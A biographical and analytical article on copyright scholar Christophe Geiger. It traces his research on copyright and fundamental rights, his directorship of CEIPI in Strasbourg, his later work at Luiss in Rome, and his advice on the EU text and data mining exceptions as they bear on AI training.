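# Christophe Geiger: copyright scholar, from CEIPI Strasbourg to LUISS Rome

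## Legal training and early research in Munich

Christophe Geiger is a professor of law at Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome who specialises in copyright and its relation to human rights. Copyright scholars joined debates about AI because developers train generative models, which produce text, pictures and music, on very large numbers of human works. Training usually involves copying these works, which raises the legal questions of whether developers need permission and whether authors should be paid. In *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI* (2024), Geiger argues that developers may train their systems but owe human authors payment when the purpose is commercial. He reached this view using a method he had developed some twenty years earlier, in a French doctoral thesis and at a research institute in Munich, when lawyers were arguing about copy-protected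 discs and online news.

### Copyright in brief

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights to permit or forbid certain uses of a work, such as copying. If a woman buys a film on DVD and wants a second copy to keep at her parents' house, in principle she needs permission to make it. Many countries, however, have an exception for private copying. An exception (or limitation) allows a use without the right holder's permission, sometimes free and sometimes against payment. For private copies, the payment is often a levy on blank discs and devices. The film's director may also have non-financial rights, called moral rights, to have her name on the work and to object if someone distorts it. Cutting her name from the credits would raise a moral rights problem regardless of any payment.

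Treaties require any copyright exception a government creates to pass the three-step test. The exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the right holder's legitimate interests. For the DVD, lawyers would argue about whether private copying is narrow enough to count as a special case, how many sales the copies replace, and whether the levy makes up for the harm.

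### The doctoral thesis

Geiger, who grew up with French and German as mother tongues, studied the law of both countries at Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne and Saarbrücken and graduated from both universities, according to his CV at Luiss University. He began working as a freelance lawyer-linguist for the Court of Justice of the European Union in 1997 and taught law at the Institut français in Amsterdam in 1999 and 2000. He defended his doctorate at the University of Montpellier in December 2003. LexisNexis published the thesis in September 2004 as *Droit d'auteur et droit du public à l'information* ("Copyright and the Public's Right to Information"), and the French Institut de recherche en propriété intellectuelle awarded it a prize for the best thesis of the year in intellectual property law. The World Intellectual Property Organization's library record independently confirms the university,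 the year and the book, while the information about the prize and the earlier degrees comes from his own CV.

Geiger's *Droit d'auteur et droit du public à l'information* is about the conflict between the public's claim to information and an author's power to forbid copying. In his review of the book, Jacques de Werra (2005) illustrated this conflict with a dispute then in the news, in which Agence France-Presse accused Google of unlawfully reproducing its dispatches on Google News. Geiger compared French, German and American law. In his view, French law favours the author's private interests, German lawyers are more used to weighing interests against each other, and American law leans towards the public interest. He did not overstate the contrast, since the economic side of copyright was growing on both sides of the Atlantic, to the benefit of the companies that exploit works.

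He then turned to the constitutions. An author can base copyright on the constitutional protection of property. Freedom of expression and freedom of art can be invoked both by an author and by the person the author wants to stop. Geiger concluded that where a fundamental right justifies an exception to copyright, the public has a right to the use, rather than just an interest that a court may take into account. One consequence is that a contract between a publisher and a reader should not be able to remove the exception.

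Geiger then examined copyright's own limits (what counts as a work, what the exclusive right covers, how long it lasts and which exceptions exist) and found them too weak to secure the public's right to information. Legislators had lowered the threshold for protection, created special rights that came close to ownership of information, lengthened the term and kept exceptions narrow. He also looked outside copyright, to broadcasting law and the general doctrine of abuse of rights, but found that these could provide only limited help. The remaining option was for courts to make more use of fundamental rights in copyright cases, as some French and German courts had already done.

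De Werra admired the book but thought it left the hardest point, whether an exception overrides a contract, for judges to decide case by case. He also pointed to contrary language in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, under which one exception for the press applies only if the right holder has not expressly reserved the use. He read a 2003 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice as allowing courts to consider fundamental rights only when interpreting exceptions already in the statute. Isabelle Vereecken (2005), in her *Recension* of the book, liked that Geiger invoked the public's right for the good of everyone with a stake in copyright, including authors, but found some of the footnotes excessive.

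### Munich and the turn to fundamental rights

Geiger probably wrote at least part of the thesis in Munich. His CV lists him as a research assistant at the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property, Competition and Tax Law from 2001, although its narrative section dates his arrival to after the defence. De Werra also credited the richness of the book's sources to the institute's library. From 2003 to 2008 Geiger was a senior researcher and head of the department for France and French-speaking Africa. He took a post in Strasbourg in 2007 and was an affiliated senior research fellow in Munich from 2008 to 2022. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* confirms the affiliation, but not the early dates.

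Geiger developed the thesis further in two articles of 2006. In *La privatisation de l'information par la propriété intellectuelle*, he argued that copyright, which legislators designed to protect authors and encourage them to create for society's benefit, had become a mechanism for protecting investment. He proposed applying copyright's basic principles properly, borrowing from other fields of law, or rewriting the rules. The more ambitious article was *"Constitutionalising" Intellectual Property Law?*, which he updated as a chapter for Paul Torremans's collection *Intellectual Property and Human Rights* (2008). Geiger uses "constitutionalising" to mean basing a field of law on the rights in constitutions and human rights treaties, and interpreting and reforming its rules accordingly.

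Geiger's argument starts from the view that intellectual property law is legitimate only as long as it fulfils its function in society. He found this idea in Thomas Aquinas and in the nineteenth-century German jurists Josef Kohler and Otto von Gierke. He therefore asked why copyright exists, and found both of the usual answers inadequate.

According to natural law theories, a work belongs to its author because it is the product of the author's labour and personality. Geiger objected that this reasoning could support opposite conclusions. In the nineteenth century, some writers appealed to nature to demand eternal copyright, while others did so to deny that anyone could own an intangible thing. The reasoning also does little to justify rights in a database or a routine piece of software, which bear no trace of anybody's personality. On the utilitarian view, society grants the right to encourage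 creation. But authors often create for reasons other than money, and they are paid only after the work is finished, so somebody else has to finance it. That makes copyright more of an incentive for the company than for the author, and Geiger thought it unsurprising that legislators had shifted protection towards companies.

Fundamental rights, he argued, preserve what was sound in both theories. His model is Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Its second paragraph gives authors a right to the protection of their moral and material interests, and its first gives everyone a right to take part in cultural life and share in scientific advancement. Around this he grouped the other relevant rights:

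- On the author's side stand the right to property, which the European Court of Human Rights has applied to intellectual property, and, for moral rights, the right to privacy or freedom of expression.
- On the user's side stand freedom of expression and information, privacy and human dignity.

For Geiger, no fundamental right ranks above the others. A judge weighing them identifies the rights on each side and reads the copyright statute in their light, looking for a proportionate result. Exceptions are not read narrowly by default, because the person relying on one has a right equal in value to the exclusive right. The work's creativity also matters. The author's claim is strong if the work bears a personal stamp, but weak if the law mainly protects an investment. If the statute leaves no room for a fair result, the judge may in exceptional cases apply the fundamental right from outside copyright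 law and limit the exclusive right.

The *Magill* case, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1995, illustrates what would change. Broadcasters had used their copyright to block a new television guide, and the Court dealt with the case through competition law. Under Geiger's method, the broadcasters' power to forbid the guide would be hard to defend, because programme listings contain little of anyone's personality and must be weighed against the public's right to information and the freedom to create something new. The broadcasters might still have a claim to payment. Geiger suggested that legislators consider replacing the exclusive right with a right to remuneration whenever the use of an existing creation makes a new one possible. He noted that Article 27 leaves room for this because it protects authors' material interests without requiring that the protection take the form of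 property.

### Too vague, or too good for right holders

Opponents replied that these rights are too broad for a judge to use in deciding where copyright ends. Geiger conceded in the chapter for Torremans that people can abuse such loosely worded rights, and that it is unsatisfying to correct copyright with rules from outside it. He would have preferred legislators to make the corrections, but European and international rules left national parliaments little room to do so, and he thought parliaments often lacked the courage to use the room they had. He therefore proposed doing the balancing within copyright law. Once copyright is founded on fundamental rights, a judge only has to ask whether a particular application of the statute is consistent with the objectives of those rights.

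This shifts the discretion more than it removes it, because two judges who agree on the foundation can still disagree about a television guide. *Constitutional Foundations and Constitutionalization of IP Law* (2015) raises a related worry that the process may alter the balance between courts and legislators.

Another danger is that the balancing favours right holders, because property is a fundamental right too. Article 17(2) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights reads in full: "Intellectual property shall be protected." Geiger saw early that investors could also rely on this sentence, since it mentions neither a creator nor any limit. He argued that property in the constitutional sense has a social function. He cited a decision from the early 1970s on school books, in which the German Constitutional Court held that the economic exploitation of a work belongs in principle to the author,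 but that the constitution does not guarantee the author every form of it. In his 2024 article he added that courts must read Article 17(2) in light of other human rights texts, which put the human creator at the centre.

EU judges have only partly followed Geiger. In *The Constitutionalization of Intellectual Property Law in the EU*, Geiger and Izyumenko (2019) saw progress in three copyright rulings of the EU's Court of Justice and wanted further steps. *The Unproductive "Overconstitutionalization" of EU Copyright and Trademark Law* is much harsher. It argues that protection is still the rule in EU law and room for competing rights the exception, and that the Court's talk of balance falsely suggests there is space for everyone. Geiger still defends the method as transparent and workable. Both could be right, since the criticism concerns how the Court has used fundamental rights, and Geiger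 had asked for something more demanding.

### The three-step test

Geiger's work on the three-step test addresses the same imbalance. Delegates first agreed on a version of the test at the 1967 Stockholm conference to revise the Berne Convention. Versions of it later appeared in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, in several copyright treaties, and in the EU's 2001 copyright directive.

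On a strict reading of the three-step test, an exception that fails any one step fails altogether. A World Trade Organization panel read the parallel test for patents this way in 2000. The French Supreme Court took a similar approach in February 2006, in a dispute over private copying of the film *Mulholland Drive*. Under this reading, if copying a DVD at home conflicts with normal exploitation, the copier's reasons and any levy she has paid no longer matter. Geiger proposed applying the steps in reverse order. A court would begin with the legitimate interests on both sides, where it can weigh fundamental rights and proportionality. It would then use normal exploitation as a corrective against heavy losses, counting only the core of the exclusive right as normal exploitation. He argued that almost any use could otherwise conflict with normal exploitation.

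In 2008 Geiger initiated and co-ordinated the declaration *A Balanced Interpretation of the "Three-Step Test" in Copyright Law* with Reto Hilty, a director of the Munich institute, and Jonathan Griffiths and Uma Suthersanen of Queen Mary, University of London. He is listed first of the four. Another 26 experts helped draft the declaration and were its first signatories. Geiger and Sylvie Nérisson wrote the French version. On its page for the declaration, the Max Planck Institute dates the publication to 1 September 2008, at a conference in Munich, but Monika Ermert, reporting for Intellectual Property Watch, dated the conference to 21–23 July.

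The signatories wanted courts to assess the three steps together and to interpret exceptions according to their purpose. Legislators could write open-ended exceptions as long as their scope was reasonably foreseeable. Courts could extend existing exceptions to similar facts or, where their legal system allowed it, create new ones. An exception based on important competing considerations would not conflict with normal exploitation, particularly if right holders received adequate compensation, which could be below the market rate. The signatories also asked courts to consider creators as well as the companies that acquire their rights, because a company will usually oppose an exception that reduces its profits, while a creator may gain from one if the law guarantees the creator a share of the compensation.

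William Patry called the declaration exciting on his copyright blog, but it is not binding. Its reading of TRIPS is also open to dispute. The patent, design and trademark versions of the three-step test in TRIPS mention the interests of third parties, and the copyright version does not. The declaration treats this as an omission for judges to correct, but a critic could read it as deliberate.

Geiger returned to the subject in *The Three-Step-Test Revisited* (2014), written with Gervais and Senftleben. They concluded that the test does not prevent a country from letting its courts identify permitted uses case by case, and that legislators could even use it as a model for a flexible exception similar to American fair use, under which judges weigh a set of factors. Senftleben has since objected that the EU copyright directives of 2001 and 2019 use the test only to further restrict exceptions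 that are already precisely defined.

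## Directing CEIPI in Strasbourg and the move to LUISS in Rome

In 2007, while still head of a department in Munich, Geiger became an associate professor in Strasbourg. By September 2008 he was running the university's Centre for International Intellectual Property Studies (CEIPI, from its French initials). He was a slightly odd fit, because he had made his name arguing that copyright had drifted towards protecting companies, and CEIPI mostly taught people how to obtain and defend patents.

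### A school for patent attorneys

CEIPI gives its founding date as 6 September 1963, when it was set up within the Strasbourg law faculty. Its founders were Daniel Bastian, a law professor, and Hubert Forestier, a chemist. The centre still teaches law to engineers and scientists as well as to lawyers. A patent attorney drafting an application for a new drug has to understand both the chemistry and what an examiner will accept.

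CEIPI owes much of its size to a diplomatic bargain. In 1973 European governments signed the convention behind the European Patent Office, which examines patent applications for all the member countries together. A portrait of the centre published by GRUR (2017), the German intellectual property association, describes an informal agreement from that time that France would support Munich as the Office's seat and Strasbourg would prepare candidates for the European qualifying examination, which patent attorneys normally have to pass before they can represent clients at the Office. By 2017 CEIPI had trained more than 42,000 people, more than 36,500 of them on its European patent courses, according to figures that presumably came from the centre.

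The centre has three sections, whose work CEIPI describes as follows:

- The French section teaches engineers, scientists and law students. An engineer without professional experience spends a year there, one semester on patents and one on trademarks and designs, while someone already in the profession can take a nine-week course on patents. Law students take a master's degree.
- The international section trains working patent professionals across Europe, prepares them for the qualifying examination, and offers a diploma in patent litigation and a master's in managing intellectual property.
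- The research section, which dates from 2006, organises conferences, supervises doctorates, publishes books and advises public bodies.

A Director General runs CEIPI and answers to a large board. The University of Strasbourg's *Statuts* for the centre give board seats to the heads of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the European Patent Office, the EU's intellectual property office and the French patent office (INPI), and to a committee of the French employers' federation.

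### Director General, 2008 to 2019

The board met in Paris on 6 June 2008 and unanimously chose Geiger to succeed Yves Reboul, who had served two five-year terms. CEIPI (2008) called his profile "a perfect match" for its European and international projects. The European Patent Office's *New Director appointed* (2008) also reported the vote, so this appointment is better confirmed than most of his career. He took office on 1 September. On 5 June 2009, the board also put him in charge of research, replacing Joanna Schmidt-Szalewski, who was about to retire (CEIPI, 2009). He became a full professor in September 2015.

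On 5 December 2008, three months into Geiger's first term, the centre replaced "Industrial" in its name with "Intellectual". Industrial property covers patents, trademarks and designs, but not copyright. CEIPI does not credit Geiger with the change, though it suited a director who worked on copyright.

The board re-elected him unanimously in December 2012 at WIPO's Geneva headquarters. He had told the members that he wanted to consolidate what the centre already did, extend its reach and do more research. CEIPI's *Christophe GEIGER reelected Director General and Director of the Research Department* reports that the board particularly liked having general management and research work so closely together. A month later the research section began a joint programme with Strasbourg's economists on the law and economics of intellectual property.

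According to his Luiss CV, Geiger created a master's in European and international intellectual property law, which he directed from 2009 to 2021. He also co-directed the master's in intellectual property law and management from 2008 to 2020, and created a diploma with the university in Skopje, which he directed from 2010 to 2017. GRUR reported six master's programmes at the centre in 2017 but not who had started them, so the claim that he created courses rests on his own account.

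### The European network and the books

CEIPI also belongs to the European Intellectual Property Institutes Network (EIPIN), which brings students from several countries together for conferences and joint projects. Geiger's CV lists him as a founding member. The Queen Mary Intellectual Property Research Institute's *Partnerships* is hard to reconcile with this, since it lists institutes as the founders and gives the year as 1999, eight years before he joined Strasbourg. He may have taken part in some other capacity, but he did not bring CEIPI into the network as the centre's director.

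Geiger's contribution to EIPIN's joint doctorate is much clearer. He was the scientific co-ordinator for Strasbourg, one of five universities that applied for EU money in January 2016, with Maastricht co-ordinating. The €3.8 million project recruited 15 doctoral students, three of them at CEIPI. CEIPI said each student would spend 18 months at a partner university, do placements outside academia and receive a joint degree from two of the universities. One of the Strasbourg students worked on adapting copyright to the digital economy, another on innovation and ethics, and the third on court systems. The outside partners included the drug industry's European federation, Ericsson and two bodies that represent authors and composers, so students who might later criticise intellectual property law would see it from the point of view of those who depend on it.

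Geiger was general editor of CEIPI's French book series from 2008 to 2020, and until 2020 he also edited or co-edited two English-language series for the centre. Two CEIPI conferences, "Constructing European Intellectual Property" in 2011 and "Intellectual Property and the Judiciary" in 2016, led to edited volumes with the same titles in 2013 and 2018. *The Intellectual Property System in a Time of Change*, number 64 in the French series, came out of the centre's fiftieth anniversary.

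Geiger's two research handbooks probably came about in much the same way. The *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Intellectual Property* (2015) followed a three-day conference on the subject in April 2013. It covers the field he had helped define in his articles on "constitutionalising" intellectual property.

The *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Investment Law* (2020) covers a narrower conflict, between investment treaties and states' power to limit intellectual property. These treaties often allow a foreign company to take a state to arbitration over harm to its investment, and a patent can count as an investment. The drug company Eli Lilly brought such a claim against Canada after Canadian courts invalidated two of its patents, and lost in 2017. If a claim like this succeeded, a government could have to pay compensation for a limit on intellectual property that its own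 courts considered lawful. In April 2018 Geiger had directed an EIPIN congress on the problem at the European Parliament's premises in Strasbourg, with arbitrators, trade officials and academics. Its title included a question about what safeguards remained for intellectual property's "social function", an idea he had also used to argue against reading the right to property as unlimited.

### How his time in Strasbourg ended

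Independent accounts of Geiger's directorship are scarce. The fullest is Intellectual Property Watch's *Top European IP Experts Hail CEIPI's 50 Years With Vision* (2015), a report on the anniversary conference of November 2014, but its coverage of Geiger is mainly a summary of his own speech. He described CEIPI's work as training, research and bringing the profession together. He said the centre was teaching patent law in 41 European cities and that he wanted its research side to become a think tank. He called the board a "who's who of IP". Yves Lapierre, the head of INPI, placed the centre at the heart of the international system, but INPI had a seat on that board. Another speaker, Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute in Munich, complained that in EU lawmaking "strong industry interests" seemed to do better than the scattered interests of users.

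CEIPI's statutes limit a Director General to two five-year terms, as they did before their 2024 revision. Geiger's second term began on 1 September 2013 and should have ended in August 2018, but he stayed another year. CEIPI did not explain the extension in its announcements.

Meanwhile, on 28 November 2017, CEIPI's board decided to reorganise the centre. According to CEIPI, the board elected Benoît Battistelli, then president of the European Patent Office, as its chairman the same day. Battistelli (2018) explained in *CEIPI's governance and management team* that from September 2019 the directors of the three sections would form a management board, and one of them would be Director General, as first among equals. CEIPI's board had unanimously elected Yann Basire, a trademark specialist who directed the French section, to that post. Battistelli gave continuity and a better balance between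 the sections as reasons for the reform, and did not mention Geiger. When Basire took over on 1 September 2019, CEIPI (2019) thanked Geiger for developing the centre.

Geiger continued as research director until 31 December 2020. CEIPI reported that he had resigned before the end of his mandate and that Franck Macrez, an associate professor at the centre, took over the next day. It thanked Geiger for his work since 2009 and gave no reason for the resignation. He remained a professor in Strasbourg until September 2021 and was still involved in the centre's research that May, when he directed the online closing conference of the EIPIN doctorate at the end of the month.

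### Rome

By then Geiger was already teaching at Luiss. He taught a course there as an adjunct professor in spring 2020 and later returned as a visiting professor. His CV lists the start of the visiting post as September 2020 in its career table and as spring 2021 in its narrative section. He became a full professor in October 2021. His main courses cover copyright, EU and international intellectual property law, new technologies, and human rights and sustainability.

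From 2022 to 2024 he was president of ATRIP, the International Association for the Advancement of Teaching and Research in Intellectual Property. He had sat on its executive committee since 2014. He was also a visiting professor at New York University's law school in spring 2017 and autumn 2023, and a visiting research fellow at its innovation law centre in spring 2021. Profiles at Luiss Business School and elsewhere repeat the ATRIP dates and the two professorships in almost the same words as the CV, so they probably draw on a biography he supplied and are weak confirmation.

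In 2024 Geiger founded the Innovation Law and Ethics Observatory (ILEO) at Luiss. The university's page *ILEO* dates its creation to April, while his CV lists him as director from May. Its researchers study how the law can encourage innovation while respecting ethical principles and the interests of future generations. They concentrate on digital subjects such as artificial intelligence and the regulation of online platforms, though the remit includes older industries. The observatory publishes research, runs lectures and conferences, offers advice to European and international policymakers, and has a study group for students. Luiss lists among its events the 42nd ATRIP Congress, on whether the digital economy needs "a New Social Contract".

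Much of the young observatory's public record so far consists of meetings and agreements. Its members held a kick-off meeting on 23 September 2024, where Geiger and three colleagues spoke about copyright and its governance. On 23 January 2025 he signed an agreement with Oxford's intellectual property research centre that covers joint research, conferences and staff exchanges, according to Luiss's *Cooperation Agreement between ILEO and OIPRC*. A similar agreement links the observatory to the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, whose director, Martin Senftleben, had written with Geiger on the three-step test.

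Geiger's position in Rome appears unchanged in 2026. On 18 August, the Huazhong University of Science and Technology listed him in *Visiting Professor* (2026) as a visiting professor in Wuhan, where he had also taught in 2018. It described him as still a professor at Luiss and director of the observatory.

### *Human Rights and Intellectual Property before the European Courts*

The largest book of Geiger's Rome years is *Human Rights and Intellectual Property Before the European Courts*, an 850-page commentary he wrote with Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam, its first author. Edward Elgar published it on 19 December 2025, though two of Geiger's CVs still list it as forthcoming, one of them with the year 2024.

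Geiger and Izyumenko had been writing about human rights and intellectual property for years. In *Intellectual Property before the European Court of Human Rights* (2018), they surveyed that court's decisions and saw a human rights framework for intellectual property emerging from them. In *Shaping Intellectual Property Rights Through Human Rights Adjudication* (2020), they asked why European judges had come to use human rights so often in intellectual property disputes. They pointed to the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights the highest legal rank in the Union, and to national courts, which apply the European Convention on Human Rights directly in cases between private parties.

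The book extends the survey to the EU's Court of Justice and covers more than 200 cases from 1952 to 2025. Scholars had overlooked many of these cases or had no translation of them, according to the publisher's abstract, reproduced in the ECHR Blog's *New Book on Intellectual Property Before the ECtHR* (2026). Chapters of analysis alternate with commentaries on selected decisions. Besides the familiar subjects of property and freedom of expression, the book examines privacy, the freedom to conduct a business, non-discrimination, the right to a fair trial and the right to good administration in disputes over copyright, trademarks and patents.

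The argument that freedom of expression should limit copyright reaches the two courts in different forms. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states. In *Ashby Donald v. France* (2013), French courts had convicted three photographers of copyright infringement for putting pictures of fashion shows online without the fashion houses' permission. The judges accepted that the conviction interfered with the photographers' freedom of expression, but found the interference justified. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and in 2019 it held that freedom of expression cannot justify exceptions to copyright beyond those in the EU's 2001 directive. A user who relies on free speech there must tie the argument to one of the directive's exceptions, whereas before the human rights court the user can challenge the result itself. Geiger's method, in which a judge may exceptionally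 limit copyright on grounds outside the statute, is closer to the human rights court's approach.

IViR, the Amsterdam institute, held a launch on 2 April 2026 with Senftleben among the commentators, and called the book the first comprehensive analysis of its subject. IViR employs Izyumenko, so its judgment is not independent. But the book does give critics of Geiger's method far more material to test it on than the few famous rulings they usually argue about.

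## Advising the European Parliament on text and data mining

Geiger has also tried to influence copyright law before it reaches the courts. In 2009 he wrote a report on the future of copyright for a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. His CV at Luiss University describes him as an external expert for the European Parliament and the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). The work is much the same for both. The expert answers officials' questions in a report, and sometimes in person, but the advice is not binding.

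For EUIPO, Geiger and Franciska Schönherr compared the answers to 15 common consumer questions about copyright under the laws of the 28 countries then in the EU. The answers varied, particularly on exceptions. Geiger used this finding in *Opinion of the CEIPI on the European Commission's Proposal to Reform Copyright* (2017), which he wrote with Giancarlo Frosio and Oleksandr Bulayenko, researchers at the Strasbourg centre he directed. They argued that all exceptions in EU copyright law, most of which were optional for member states, should be compulsory.

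The European Copyright Society is a group of scholars who publish uncommissioned opinions on EU copyright legislation and court cases. According to his own CV, Geiger was a founding member and chaired its board in 2014 and 2015. In January 2017 the Society warned in an opinion on the EU's planned copyright reform that publishers could defeat a new exception for text and data mining by refusing access to their works. Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko quoted the warning later that year, but it was hardly independent support, since Geiger was a member of the Society.

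### How mining works, and where it copies

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of digital text and data to find patterns. Suppose a pharmacologist wants to know which drugs are mentioned alongside liver damage in 50,000 journal articles. Her software first copies the articles and converts them into a machine-readable format. It then extracts the names of drugs and symptoms, recombines them, and looks for patterns, such as a drug that appears with liver damage more often than chance would predict.

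Copyright does not protect the fact that a drug harms the liver, but the first step of mining reproduces whole articles. The second step can also count as copying, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that copyright might cover an extract of only 11 words. If the articles come from a database, taking a substantial part of it may infringe a separate EU right that protects the database maker's investment. Geiger and his colleagues noted that a tool might infringe neither right if it goes through the articles one at a time and copies only a few words.

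EU law already had an exception for temporary copies, but it applied only to copies that were transient or incidental and had no economic significance of their own. A pharmacologist who keeps her copies so that others can check her results would have trouble meeting those conditions. Her library's subscription might also forbid mining, and colleagues in another member state might work under different exceptions. In the United States, by contrast, an appeals court had ruled that Google's copying of whole books for a searchable database was fair use.

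### The Commission's proposal

On 14 September 2016, the European Commission proposed a new exception in Article 3 of its draft copyright directive. Every member state would have to let research organisations copy works for text and data mining, as long as they had lawful access to the works and were doing scientific research. Universities would qualify, as would non-profit institutes unless a company controlled them and had preferential access to their results. Contracts could not override the exception, but publishers could protect the security and integrity of their networks.

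One of the Parliament's policy departments commissioned a legal analysis of this proposal from Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko for the legal affairs committee. They spoke at a workshop in Brussels on 22 February 2018, and the Parliament published *The Exception for Text and Data Mining (TDM) in the Proposed Directive* (2018) five days later. Agence Europe's *In copyright domain, European Parliament study recommends broader exception for text mining* attributed the study to the Parliament's research service, which made the advice look more official than it was.

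Geiger and his co-authors concluded that the EU needed a specific, compulsory exception for text and data mining, but one that went beyond research organisations, according to *Study published on the legal aspects of Copyright Directive* (2018), a summary by CREATe, the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre. They also reviewed the advantages of adding an "open clause" to the EU's list of exceptions. A companion briefing for the Parliament, *The Exception for Text and Data Mining (TDM) in the Proposed Directive – Technical Aspects* (2018), likewise warned that legal uncertainty might hold back mining in Europe.

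### The case for a wider exception

In their 2017 opinion, Geiger and his co-authors welcomed a compulsory exception that no contract could override. Their main objection was to the choice of beneficiaries. A start-up, a journalist or an unaffiliated researcher might pay for the same articles as a university and run the same software, yet still need permission to mine. They adopted the research community's slogan that "the right to read should be the right to mine". The Commission had suggested that companies could benefit by forming partnerships with research organisations, but small firms said they had no time to set these up.

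They also saw problems for the researchers whom the Commission did want to help:

- The exception covered only scientific research. A university whose database licence mentioned only education might wonder whether it had to pay again before mining.
- Publishers could raise subscription prices to include the value of mining. Rich universities would be able to buy access to enough databases for a thorough project, and poorer ones, often in poorer member states, would not.
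- A publisher could block mining with technical locks, or with network security measures that went too far. The authors wanted the directive to say plainly that neither could defeat the exception.

The open clause addressed new technologies more generally. A fixed list of exceptions does not cover them when they appear, and legislators may take years to add them. Relying only on an open rule like American fair use makes it hard for users to predict what a court will allow, and this uncertainty favours companies that can afford to litigate. Geiger and his colleagues proposed keeping the list and adding a clause for uses not yet on it that are justified by fundamental rights or an important public interest. The three-step test could have served as the clause's basis. Geiger had held this position for years before applying it to the bill.

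Their economic argument was weaker. They cited estimates that better use of data could be worth hundreds of billions to Europe, but these came from a 2011 McKinsey report on big data in general, which is poor evidence of what a wider copyright exception would be worth.

### The publishers' case

Publishers also had reasons to want a narrow exception. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, acknowledged that publishers were developing their own mining services, but complained that this made mining harder for subscribers. A publisher that has spent money turning its archive into clean, searchable files can reasonably expect a drug company to pay for using them. If anyone with a subscription may mine for free, the publisher loses some of its most likely customers. Publishers could also argue under the three-step test that selling mining licences was becoming part of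 the normal exploitation of their journals.

Text and data mining also carries practical risks. Software that downloads thousands of articles can slow a publisher's servers, and a full copy of an archive on somebody else's computer may leak. The Commission's draft allowed protective measures because of the first risk.

The risk of overloading servers is a poor reason to treat a start-up differently from a university, because the load depends on how each one downloads. The argument for licensing is stronger. Geiger and his colleagues replied that a mining project may need permission from many publishers, so the cost of negotiating could stop the project even if each publisher asked a fair price. That is a good argument against letting publishers forbid mining, but it does not show that commercial users should mine for free.

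### Articles 3 and 4 as adopted

The EU adopted the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (CDSM Directive) on 17 April 2019. It contains two exceptions for text and data mining, one more than the Commission had proposed. The table compares these exceptions with what Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko had asked for.

| | Geiger and colleagues | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Anyone with lawful access | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | Anyone with lawful access |
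| Purpose | Any | Scientific research | Any |
| Can right holders prevent it? | No, neither by contract nor by technical locks | No | Yes, by opting out |
| Open clause | Yes | None | None |

Article 4(3) lets right holders opt out of the exception by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", which for works online can mean a machine-readable notice. A start-up can mine a newspaper's website until the newspaper posts such a notice, after which the start-up needs permission. A university doing scientific research can mine the site despite the notice.

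The two articles also differ on keeping copies. Article 4 lets miners keep them for as long as mining requires. *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič for the library association LIBER and the campaign group Communia, explains that researchers may keep copies under Article 3 and that neither a contract nor technical protection can stop them.

On paper, Geiger and his colleagues got the wider circle of beneficiaries. But the new beneficiaries were not protected against contracts that override the exception, although Geiger and his colleagues had said the exception would be of no practical use without that protection. The scholars did not get an open clause either, and most of the older EU exceptions remained optional. Both articles still required lawful access, so their concern about rich and poor universities still applies.

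The study probably deserves little credit for what did change, because many others wanted the same changes, some of them earlier. Germany's upper house had warned in 2016 that the Commission's narrow text could put European data analysis firms out of business. Almost a year before the study appeared, the legal affairs committee's first rapporteur, Therese Comodini Cachia, had drafted amendments on mining that Communia called "quite positive" in *European Parliament legal affairs committee pushes for strong exception* (2017). Universities and research libraries were campaigning too. In July 2018 the American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson also argued in *The EU's Controversial Digital Single Market Directive* (2018) that the exception was too restrictive.

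The two main changes also have more direct explanations. In *The European Parliament's position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018), the international library federation IFLA credits libraries' own lobbying for the inclusion of libraries and cultural heritage institutions in Article 3. In *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* (2022), Margoni and Kretschmer trace Article 4 to a proposal by the Dutch delegation. The law firm Reed Smith's guide *Text and data mining in the EU* describes the opt-out as a concession to right holders at the very last stage. The idea was somewhat older, since the position the Parliament adopted on 12 September 2018 already contained a second exception, open to anyone, that right holders could override. That version let member states choose whether to adopt the exception, and the final directive made it compulsory.

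Margoni and Kretschmer cite the 2018 study as an early warning about the directive, but they think nobody should need an exception to extract information from a work, because copyright was never supposed to cover facts. By creating an exception for mining, the EU implied that mining without one infringes copyright. They consider the move from requiring permission to letting rightholders opt out important but insufficient. Their criticism also applies to Geiger, who had asked for a broader exception. In his defence, the copying needed to begin mining was already legally risky in 2017, and a researcher who wanted to start work could not wait for courts to decide that it was lawful.

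### From mining to machine learning

The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information. Margoni and Kretschmer read this as covering most machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples and applies them to new cases. Geiger had linked mining to machine learning well before generative AI came into wide use in late 2022. With Frosio and Bulayenko he wrote *Crafting a Text and Data Mining Exception for Machine Learning* (2018) for a collection on intellectual property and AI that he co-edited. In 2020, Geiger, Sean Flynn and João Pedro Quintais called for international action on researchers' rights in AI.

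Geiger made his case most fully in *The Missing Goal-Scorers in the Artificial Intelligence Team* (2021), an essay for a volume on intellectual property and sports in honour of the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz. He compared the EU's AI strategy to a football team without strikers. The Commission had announced big ambitions for AI in February 2020 and proposed an AI law in April 2021, but ignored copyright exceptions both times. Because a machine has to copy, store and process existing data to learn from it, he argued, countries with more flexible exceptions would have an advantage.

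Geiger also argued from fundamental rights, deriving a right to research partly from the freedom to seek and receive information in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He objected that the Commission's original proposal had left out start-ups, independent researchers and journalists. He gave the example of Covid-19, where developing treatments meant analysing very large amounts of data from around the world. He wanted the EU to revise its mining rules promptly and, until then, member states to apply the directive in line with fundamental rights.

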